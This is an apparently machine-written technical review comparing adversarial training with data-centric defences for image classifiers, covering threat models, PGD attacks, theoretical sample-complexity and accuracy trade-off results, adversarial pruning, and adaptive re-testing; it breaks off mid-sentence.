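# Adversarial training and data-centric defences: how robust each makes a model, and at what cost

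## Two places to defend a model: the training procedure and the training set

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier can label almost every ordinary picture correctly and still mislabel pictures that have been altered in ways no person would notice.

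Engineers can try to defend a model by changing how it learns or computes its answer, or by changing the examples it learns from. The best-known method of the first kind is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs and recomputes the attacks at every step. The second kind, called data-centric defence, keeps ordinary training. For both kinds, it matters how much protection remains once an attacker knows how the defence works, and how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary inputs.

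### Small changes and the limits on them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a well-known one from a photograph of a panda. Their target was GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They shifted the image's pixel values up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

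Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as many small changes adding up. Take the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. If the image has n values, the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker shifts every value by ε so that all the changes push the sum the same way, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. With weights of average size 0.1 and shifts of 8/255 (about 0.031), the sum moves by about 9.6, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

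Another explanation bears more directly on training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions that models may rely on features that do not match human perception. If they do, the fault lies partly in the features the model can learn from the training set, and editing the set might remove that part of the problem.

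Whether a model counts as robust depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. For images, the limit is usually a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to an input, which researchers measure in two main ways. An ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") budget caps the change to each value separately. Under a budget of 8/255, every value in the image may change by up to 8 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. An ℓ2 budget caps the overall length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

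Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so a robustness figure means little without its budget. The ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to change a single value from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. The ℓ∞ budget allows an attacker to change every value by 8/255, but that change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget.

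The right perturbation size also depends on the images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Tsilivis and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.3, almost ten times as much as on CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 and pointed out that people can still read the digits after such a change, because an MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink".

Both budgets are proxies for the idea that a person would not be misled, and real attackers need not stay within them. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Robustness within a small ℓ∞ budget is not direct evidence of robustness to such attacks.

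The last part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture, the training data and any defence in place. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do tests a defence against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers, sometimes with confidence scores and sometimes with only the final label. That can still be enough for an attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real target. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

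Two percentages describe a classifier under a given threat model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack within the budget. True robust accuracy is the share it would label correctly under the worst permitted change to each input. No practical attack is certain to find that change, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true one.

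A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Tsilivis and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 73.95% on clean images, 46.37% under a one-step attack, 39.17% under a 20-step attack, and 35.35% under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that is the usual minimum test.

### One step of the standard attack

The multi-step attack in that comparison was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs two things from the model. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD repeats the following update:

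xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) )

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, y its correct label, f the model, L the loss, ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image, and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each value, +1 or −1. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted point.

For example, if a pixel value is 100 in the original image, on the 0-to-255 scale, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels allows values from 92 to 108. Attackers often start at a random point in this range, such as 107. If the gradient for this value is +0.04 and the step size is 2, the update adds 2 because the gradient is positive. The result, 109, is outside the range, so the projection returns it to 108. A gradient of +40 would also give 108, because the update uses only the gradient's sign. A gradient of −0.04 would move the value to 105,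 which the projection would leave unchanged.

The attack must also keep each value within the range of an 8-bit image, so it clips values to between 0 and 255. For an original value of 252, the budget alone would allow 260, but clipping reduces this to 255. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes this clipping for the one-step case.

Each step changes all 3,072 values at once, using a single gradient computation. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign with the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it exceeds the budget. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the one-step version for ℓ∞, which moves every value by the full budget.

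In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much the result of PGD depends on its random starting point. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. This supports using PGD to test robustness, but only where the gradients are informative. Some defences produce gradients that mislead the attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it causes PGD tests to overstate robustness.

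### Choosing parameters or choosing data

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as an optimisation problem with an attack inside it. Tsilivis and colleagues put a second problem beside it. In simplified notation:

(1) Choose parameters θ to minimise E[ max over δ in Δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

(2) Choose a training set D to minimise E[ max over δ in Δ of L( f(x + δ; D), y ) ]

In the inner part of both problems, the attacker picks from the permitted set Δ the perturbation δ that makes the loss largest for an input x with label y. E is the average over inputs of the kind the model will receive. In problem (1) the defender adjusts the model's parameters directly, and adversarial training is the usual way to approximate a solution. In problem (2) the defender can change only the training set D, and f(x; D) is the model that results from fitting to D.

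The maximum matters in both expressions because, if the worst-case loss on an input is low enough, no permitted change to that input can fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses. An average over random perturbations gives no such assurance, and training on random noise is a poor defence in practice. In tests on MNIST by Goodfellow and colleagues, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of their one-step adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size gave error rates of 86.2% in one variant and 90.4% in another, while adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

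For a given architecture, the best solution to (2) can at most match the best solution to (1), because every training set leads to some set of parameters. The case for working on the data therefore has to rest on something other than a better optimum. This does not settle which approach works better in practice, since nobody finds the exact optimum of either problem for a realistic network.

Problem (2) is also hard to solve directly. To improve a training image, the defender needs to know how changing it would change the finished model, and that depends on an entire training run. Tsilivis and colleagues avoided this by using kernel regression, in which a formula gives the fitted model's predictions directly from the training data. They chose kernels that describe infinitely wide neural networks, hoping the resulting data would also work for real networks.

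Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting the Potential of Datasets*, had a similar goal but added the rule that the training set must not get larger. They looked for a way to rewrite the set so that a model given standard training on it scores as high as possible on a measure of robustness. Standard training here means minimising error on the examples as given.

Problem (2) is attractive for practical reasons. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack computes ten gradients to build each batch of attacked images and one more to update the model, so it takes roughly eleven times as much computation as standard training for the same number of updates. A developer who switches to a new architecture has to repeat all of that computation. Vassilev and colleagues add that adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

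A robust dataset is a training set rewritten so that standard training on it yields a robust model. The extra computation would be needed only once, to build the set, and anyone could then download it and train any model on it with ordinary software. Tsilivis and colleagues had some reason to hope that this would work across models, since adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. Building the set can still take a lot of computation. Zhong and colleagues, for example, ran 300 iterations against five networks together to make their adversarial images. The approach saves computation only if the set is reused, which depends on the robustness carrying over to models that were not used to build it.

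### Sorting the defences

A defence is data-centric if the defender could hand over a finished training set and let someone else train on it in the ordinary way. This test is enough to classify most defences.

| Defence | Training examples | Training procedure | Architecture or way of predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Perturbed afresh at each step | Changed | Unchanged |
| Robust dataset | Rewritten once | Standard | Unchanged |
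| Precomputed adversarial examples | Added or swapped in once | Standard | Unchanged |
| Data pruning inside adversarial training | Some removed, the rest perturbed afresh | Changed | Unchanged |
| Robust-by-design defence | As given | Often standard | Changed |

Adversarial training is the first case that is hard to classify, because it alters training inputs. It belongs with changes to the training procedure because the altered inputs depend on the current model. Mądry and colleagues describe the method as replacing the inputs with adversarial versions and then training normally on those. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that they "continually update" their supply of examples to keep up with the model as it changes. There is no finished dataset to hand over, and a list of every image used in one run would record attacks on a succession of half-trained networks.

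Training on adversarial examples counts as a change to the training set, rather than to the training procedure, if the examples are generated once and then kept fixed. Zhong and colleagues did this for a competition run by Alibaba Group and Tsinghua University, in which entrants could change the CIFAR-10 training data but not the models. One fifth of the images in their final set were adversarial examples, and the other four fifths had common corruptions such as snow or noise. A ResNet50 trained on this set classified 60.52% of the competition's adversarial test images correctly, up from 32.73% with the original data, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 98.64% to 92.75%.

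These numbers somewhat overstate the method's robustness, because the organisers used a fixed set of adversarial test images instead of computing them against the finished ResNet50, as a white-box attacker would. Zhong and colleagues also conceded that their gains were smaller than those of the best methods that change the model or its training. Unlike adversarial training, a fixed training set cannot adapt to the flaws of the particular model later trained on it.

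Data pruning, which means removing chosen examples from a training set, is a data-centric defence when followed by standard training and a hybrid when followed by adversarial training. Any robustness in a hybrid could come from either the pruning or the adversarial training. Only a comparison with adversarial training on the full set, or on a random subset of the same size, can separate their effects.

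Robust-by-design defences rely on the model's architecture or prediction method to resist attack. Zhong and colleagues list several, including ensembles of models and added modules that clean up an input or reject it as malicious. These defences change the function that turns an image into a label and can leave the training data unchanged. The categories can overlap here too, since a designer may combine an unusual architecture with adversarial training, and their contributions to robustness again need to be separated.

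### Attacks on the input and attacks on the training set

The attacks described so far change only the input to a finished model. NIST's taxonomy calls these evasion attacks and separates them from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker interferes with training. The newest version, a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues (2026), came out on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, but the division by stage also applies to attacks on image classifiers, such as the panda example.

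Under the 2025 edition's definitions, an evasion attack is one in which the attacker modifies test inputs after training has finished. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples, and the harm normally appears once the model is in use. Backdoor poisoning needs access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in some training examples and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

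Against evasion, the defender can trust the training data and edits it to try to make the model more robust. Against poisoning, the data may already contain the attack, so a data-centric defence has to find the planted examples or limit their effect. A model can resist evasion and still be vulnerable to poisoning, because low worst-case loss under small changes to test inputs does not limit what an attacker could have taught the model through its training examples.

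## What proofs establish about robustness, training data and accuracy

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, so experiments alone cannot show what the best possible defence would achieve. Proofs can, but only for data simple enough to analyse. For evasion attacks, theorists have used proofs to work out how many training examples robustness requires and whether it must reduce clean accuracy.

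### Robustness can need more examples than accuracy

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a problem with two classes of points in d dimensions, one centred on a vector θ and the other on −θ. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and every observed coordinate contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The learner has to estimate θ from n labelled examples.

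For ordinary accuracy, one example is enough. The learner takes that example, reverses its sign if the label is −1, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With high probability this classifier mislabels at most 1% of new points. Robustness to an ℓ∞ budget of ε takes more:

- About ε²√d examples, times a constant, are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. This holds for budgets between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4.
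- With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, again times a constant, every learning method has an expected robust error close to one half.

So for a fixed budget, quadrupling the number of dimensions roughly doubles the number of examples needed. Doubling the budget quadruples it.

A numerical example shows how extra training examples improve robustness by reducing noise in the learned weights. Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. Weights learned from one example are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. On a new point, the classifier's score, counted as positive when the answer is right, averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so mistakes are very rare. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can shift every coordinate against its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200. These small changes add up in the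 way Goodfellow and colleagues described, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. If the learner averages four examples instead, the noise in the weights halves and their average size falls to about 2.15. The same attack then lowers the score by only 5,400, and the robust error is below 0.1%.

The lower bound relies on an attacker whose changes to the data don't depend on the classifier. Suppose θ is random. After n examples, the best estimates of the positive and negative classes' centres are a vector z and its negative, −z. When there are few examples, the coordinates of z are small. If none exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every positive point and add it to every negative one. Given the training examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guess.

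This limit applies to data-centric defences as much as to adversarial training. The theorem covers every method of turning n examples into a classifier, including rewriting the examples and then training on the result. A robust dataset can get round the limit only if its maker uses outside information, such as extra images or a model trained on extra images.

The limit depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1, much like the pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1 and needs only one example. Adding such a thresholding layer to a neural network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A change to the model can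 therefore replace data when the designer knows something useful about the inputs, though nobody has an equally simple rule for photographs.

Schmidt and colleagues cited a CIFAR-10 network as evidence that a shortage of data also affects robustness on real images. The adversarially trained network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Their theory would predict this gap, though other causes could also produce it.

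### Newer theory on the cost in examples

Two proofs from 2026 change how far the Gaussian result generalises. They concern guarantees that must hold for every possible distribution of data. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers, V, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. In the worst case, the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy grows in proportion to V. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) proved that the number needed for robust learning also grows only in proportion to V, whatever perturbations the attacker may use. The best earlier bound was exponential in V. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently proved the same result. They also showed that the number of examples grows at the same rate as in ordinary learning when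 no classifier in the family is perfectly robust.

These results are consistent with those of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers of the kind they used have a VC dimension of d, so in 10,000 dimensions the worst-case guarantee requires something like 10,000 examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian clouds are an unusually easy case, in which accuracy takes one example and robustness at a fixed perturbation budget takes on the order of √d. Robustness does require more examples for some distributions, but the worst-case comparison doesn't show the difference because ordinary learning already requires so many there.

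The 2026 proofs are less encouraging about adversarial training as practised. In theory, adversarial training means choosing the classifier in a family that makes the fewest errors on attacked training examples. Montasser cites an earlier proof that this method, like any other that must output a single member of the family, can fail even when V is 1. Both new methods instead train many robust classifiers on random samples of the data and take a majority vote, a technique called bagging.

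If a perfectly robust classifier exists in the family, each of these classifiers correctly labels every permitted version of the examples it was trained on. Voting helps because only classifiers whose sample omitted an example can get it wrong, and an attacker must mislead at least half of all the classifiers with the same perturbation to fool the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that if each training example is left out in turn, the vote of classifiers trained on the remaining data can be fooled on at most 60V of the left-out examples, however large the training set is.

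Montasser proved that for some families of classifiers, the vote needs at least 2^(V+1) − 1 separate robust training runs, however much data is available. For V = 20, that is about two million. Far fewer are enough for many common families, but nobody has shown that the guarantee carries over to deep networks, where each training run only approximates the ideal choice.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes another way to avoid needing extra training examples, which is to relax the robustness requirement. In some problems, a classifier that must be right on all but a small fraction of perturbations needs no more examples than an ordinary classifier, however small that fraction is. But an attacker will look for the perturbations in that fraction, so this protection is weaker than the threat models in this field usually require.

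Sample counts also don't reflect differences in how useful each example is. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues analysed a simple linear model in which hard examples lie close to the decision boundary and easy ones lie far from it. They proved that, under certain conditions, an attack during training widens the difference in loss gradient between hard and easy examples.

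The shape of the loss explains why. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the distance from the boundary, an attack that reduces s by 0.4 raises the error on a hard example at s = 0.5 from 0.38 to 0.48. For an easy example at s = 4, the error rises only from 0.018 to 0.027. Lee and colleagues argue that networks memorise such hard examples during adversarial training and become less robust as a result. If they are right, whether adding examples helps depends on which ones the developer adds.

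### One reliable feature and many fragile ones

In the Gaussian model, enough data eventually gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no amount of data does. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two kinds of features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, for which they suggest 0.95, and equals −y otherwise.
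- Each of the other d features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is very small.

When d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label 51.2% of the time. The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. A learner trained only for accuracy will rely on the weak features and largely ignore x₁.

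An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite one. The same budget barely affects x₁, whose two values are 2 apart. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

against this attacker. With p = 0.95 the multiplier is 0.95/0.05, or 19.

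| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The 19% figure follows from counting errors. On unaltered data, x₁ points to the wrong label, and so disagrees with the weak features, in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong in only 1% of all cases, so its answer can match x₁ in at most one in five of these disagreements. The attack makes x₁ and the weak features disagree in the 95% of cases where x₁ is right. These inputs look the same as the unaltered ones on which the two disagreed, so the classifier again matches x₁ at most one time in five, and 95% × 1/5 is 19%. Any errors on unaltered inputs where x₁ and the weak features agree count towards the same 1% and raise accuracy under attack by less.

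The bound covers every classifier, so neither a better architecture nor a better training set can remove the trade-off in this problem. Defences can still differ in whether they favour clean or robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training for a linear classifier with unlimited data, under slightly stricter conditions on η and p. Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features a weight of zero, so both accuracies equal p.

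### Reaching the reliable feature by editing the data

A data-centric defence could aim for the same classifier. Suppose the defender swaps the weak features of every training example with those of another example chosen at random, regardless of label. The weak features then carry no information about the label, but x₁ still matches it 95% of the time. With unlimited data, a standard linear learner therefore relies on x₁ alone and reaches 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs, as adversarial training does.

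In a finite training set of n shuffled examples, chance correlations remain, typically about 1/√n between a weak feature and the label, because random matches rarely cancel exactly. A simple learner that sets each weight to the feature's average product with the label shows the effect. Its weight on x₁ is 0.9. With 100,000 training examples, the average size of a weak feature's weight is only 0.0025, and clean accuracy is about 95%. But there are 10,000 such weights, so an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the score by about 1.6. This exceeds the 0.9 from x₁, and robust accuracy falls below 2%. With a million examples, the attacker can shift the score by only about 0.5, and robust accuracy returns to about 95%.

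Clean accuracy does not reveal the problem, since it is about 95% in both cases. Adversarial training works better on the smaller set because it penalises every weight by the amount an attacker could exploit it. As Tsipras and colleagues note, a feature is then worth using only if its correlation with the label is at least roughly ε. Chance correlations of about 0.003 are far below 0.06. The weak features' original correlations of 0.03 are also below it, so adversarial training would discard these features even if the data were not edited.

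A defender who could identify the weak features would do better to set them all to a constant, which removes any role for chance. Tsipras and colleagues tried something close to this on MNIST images of fives and sevens. They ranked pixels by their correlation with the label and trained an ordinary linear classifier on only the few with the strongest correlation. It was more robust than an adversarially trained one. In photographs of varied objects, useful features are not single pixels and are much harder to find. Researchers attempted to find them in the experiments with rewritten image datasets.

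*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) shows that the loss of accuracy also occurs outside this construction, in simplified transformers that classify a new point by reading labelled examples in their input. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training at any non-zero budget leaves a fixed amount of avoidable error on clean inputs, except in one special case. The Gaussian clouds in this proof can have unequal or correlated noise across coordinates, so the direction that best separates them may not be the hardest to attack.

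*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes another explanation, proposed by Nakkiran, that accuracy falls because robust classifiers have to be complex and the models in use are too simple. This could be true of real images, but it cannot explain the trade-off in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where the bound holds for classifiers of any complexity.

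### How far apart differently labelled images lie

For photographs, a trade-off between accuracy and robustness would be unavoidable if images of two classes were so similar that an attacker could turn one into the other within the budget. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) checked this on four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet categories into a few broad classes. For every training and test image, the paper found the nearest training image with a different label. It measured distance in ℓ∞, the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

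| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance in the table is more than twice the budget. If two images with different labels were closer than that, both could be altered into the same picture, and no classifier could then label both correctly. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel value, and two attacks of 8 levels each could close a gap of only 16. MNIST images would remain separated even at the budget of 0.3 that Tsilivis and colleagues used.

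The figures leave out a few faulty examples. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues (2020) set aside three of 73,257 training images, including one picture that appears twice with different labels. In Restricted ImageNet they found three such duplicates and two other very noisy images. *OCCAM* (2024) found only four duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues then proved that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If the classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can label each input by its nearest class. A change smaller than r leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the label stays the same. The score behind this classifier changes at a rate of at most 1/r around the data, a property called local Lipschitzness. The team also trained ordinary network architectures with the test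 images included in the training data. On CIFAR-10, this gave 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy on attacked test images. The result shows that the architecture can represent a function that fits all of these images robustly, though it doesn't measure performance on unseen images.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. The image classes they measured do not overlap, whereas Gaussian noise makes the classes overlap in the problem that Tsipras and colleagues studied. However, the theorem requires classes to be separated across every image that could occur, and Yang and colleagues measured only the images in a dataset, a gap they partly acknowledge.

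This gap is wide in high dimensions. If 50,000 examples are drawn from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, the smallest distance between differently labelled examples will be about 4.4, far more than twice the budget (0.12). This is because any two examples differ by independent noise in each weak feature, and at least one of those differences is almost certain to be large. This dataset would pass the separation test more easily than any in the table, yet no classifier for the underlying problem can exceed 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. The measurements therefore do not rule out a similar trade-off in photographs.

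In a second check, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice the threshold, so some function fits the whole randomly labelled dataset robustly. But nobody could learn to predict a random label for a new image. Separation in a dataset therefore shows that a robust fit to that dataset is possible, but it is little evidence that training can find one that works on new images.

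Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues. People name objects reliably, and small perturbations do not mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. On that view, people also give up some accuracy for robustness.

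### A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also proves that learning a robust classifier can take an impractical amount of data even when one exists. In its example, the sign of the last input value always gives the label, so a linear classifier can learn the task perfectly. The remaining values form a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each corner. An attacker can change the last value, so a robust classifier has to use the rule for the corners. Because the rule has no pattern, the training data must include most corners, and their number doubles with each added dimension, exceeding a billion at thirty dimensions.

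Even with enough data, a robust classifier can be hard to compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes problems where a robust classifier exists, a reasonable number of examples is enough to identify it, and an accurate but fragile classifier is easy to compute. Yet no efficient method that learns only from statistical averages over the data, which is a broad class, can find the robust one.

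On real images, the training results of Yang and colleagues (2020) suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but about 44% of attacked test images, which agrees with the earlier finding of Schmidt and colleagues.

### Removing points until the classes separate

Separation between training examples with different labels does protect some classifiers, and a defender can create it by deleting examples. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues called this method adversarial pruning in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019). It is meant for non-parametric classifiers, which decide from the training points near an input. The simplest is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point. The defender keeps as many training points as possible while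 making sure that any two with different labels are at least 2r apart, then trains as usual.

Six points on a line show how the method works. Let r be 1, with red points at 1, 2 and 5 and blue points at 3.5, 8 and 9. The blue point at 3.5 is too close to the red points at 2 and 5, as it is 1.5 away from each. Deleting those two red points would fix this, but the method deletes the blue point instead because that takes only one removal.

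Before pruning, a nearest-neighbour classifier changes its answer at 2.75, 4.25 and 6.5. An attacker can get the red point at 2 classified as blue by moving it to 2.8. After pruning, only the boundary at 6.5 remains, and the nearest points to it, at 5 and 8, are both 1.5 away. All five remaining points now withstand any change of up to 1. However, the pruned classifier will misclassify a blue input near 3.5 as red.

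For larger datasets, Yang and colleagues (2019) draw a link between every two differently labelled points that are too close, then look for the smallest set of points whose removal eliminates every link. With two classes, a computer can find this set efficiently. With three or more, finding it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, but a simple approximation still separates the classes and removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

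The spacing guarantees robustness for the points that remain. A change smaller than r leaves such a point less than r from its original position and more than r from every point with a different label, so its nearest neighbour still has the right label. A new input is guaranteed safe only against changes smaller than r − a, where a is its distance from the nearest remaining point of the correct class. If a is r or more, there is no guarantee.

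Yang and colleagues also showed that adversarial pruning approximates the r-optimal classifier, the one with the highest possible robust accuracy for a given distribution. They proved that finding this classifier means choosing one region per class, with the regions at least 2r apart, to maximise the probability that an example falls in the region for its own label. Adversarial pruning solves the same problem on a finite sample. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later gave conditions under which pruning followed by a non-parametric method converges to the r-optimal classifier as the sample grows.

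Tests on nine small two-class datasets show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The table gives nearest-neighbour results from Yang and colleagues (2019) with r set to 0.3. Yang and colleagues first compressed each image to 25 numbers, so the distances are not pixel differences. "Half-moons" is an artificial set of points in a plane.

| Dataset | Points kept | Clean accuracy | Average distance to the nearest adversarial example |
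|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 1,144 of 2,000 | 92% → 84% | 0.058 → 0.161 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80% → 76.5% | 0.029 → 0.075 |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 11,128 of 13,007 | 97.5% → 96.5% | 0.070 → 0.097 |

These gains are unusually trustworthy because Yang and colleagues could compute the closest adversarial example exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, so a stronger attack cannot overturn the result. A form of adversarial training that added attacked examples to the training set made the nearest-neighbour classifier less robust on eight of the nine datasets. Pruning the data in advance was clearly the better defence for this kind of model. But when r was raised to 0.5, pruning removed nearly all of one class from the half-moons data, and accuracy fell to 48%.

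Based on distances measured in 2020, adversarial pruning would remove nothing from CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 0.031. At that budget, it removes an image only if it lies within 0.062 of a differently labelled one, and the closest such pair is 0.212 apart. The defender would have to set r above 0.106, more than three times the budget, to remove any images. In SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the same budgets would affect only the handful of duplicated or mislabelled images.

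The existing separation would not protect a nearest-neighbour classifier on new CIFAR-10 images either. With random labels, the nearest differently labelled training image is usually the nearest training image of any kind. Yang and colleagues (2020) found that it was 0.475 away from a test image on average. The nearest image of the correct class will typically be at least about that far away, so with r at 0.106, r − a is well below zero.

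Neural networks do not benefit from the separation either. The classes in CIFAR-10 are already far enough apart, yet a network that Yang and colleagues trained on it in the standard way classified 93.81% of clean test images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. To make such a network robust through its training data, a defender has to change which features predict the labels rather than increase the distance between the classes.

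## Adaptive attacks: how defences are re-tested and how often they fail

Yang and colleagues found the closest adversarial example exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, but this is rarely practical for large neural networks. Most claims of robustness therefore rest on attacks that had little success. Other researchers then re-test the defence with their own attacks.

In a re-test, a successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If an attack succeeds, anyone can check that the altered images are within the perturbation budget and that the model mislabels them, which proves that the original robustness figure was too high. If it fails, the model may be robust or the attack may have been weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states the informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops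 it but still isn't robust.

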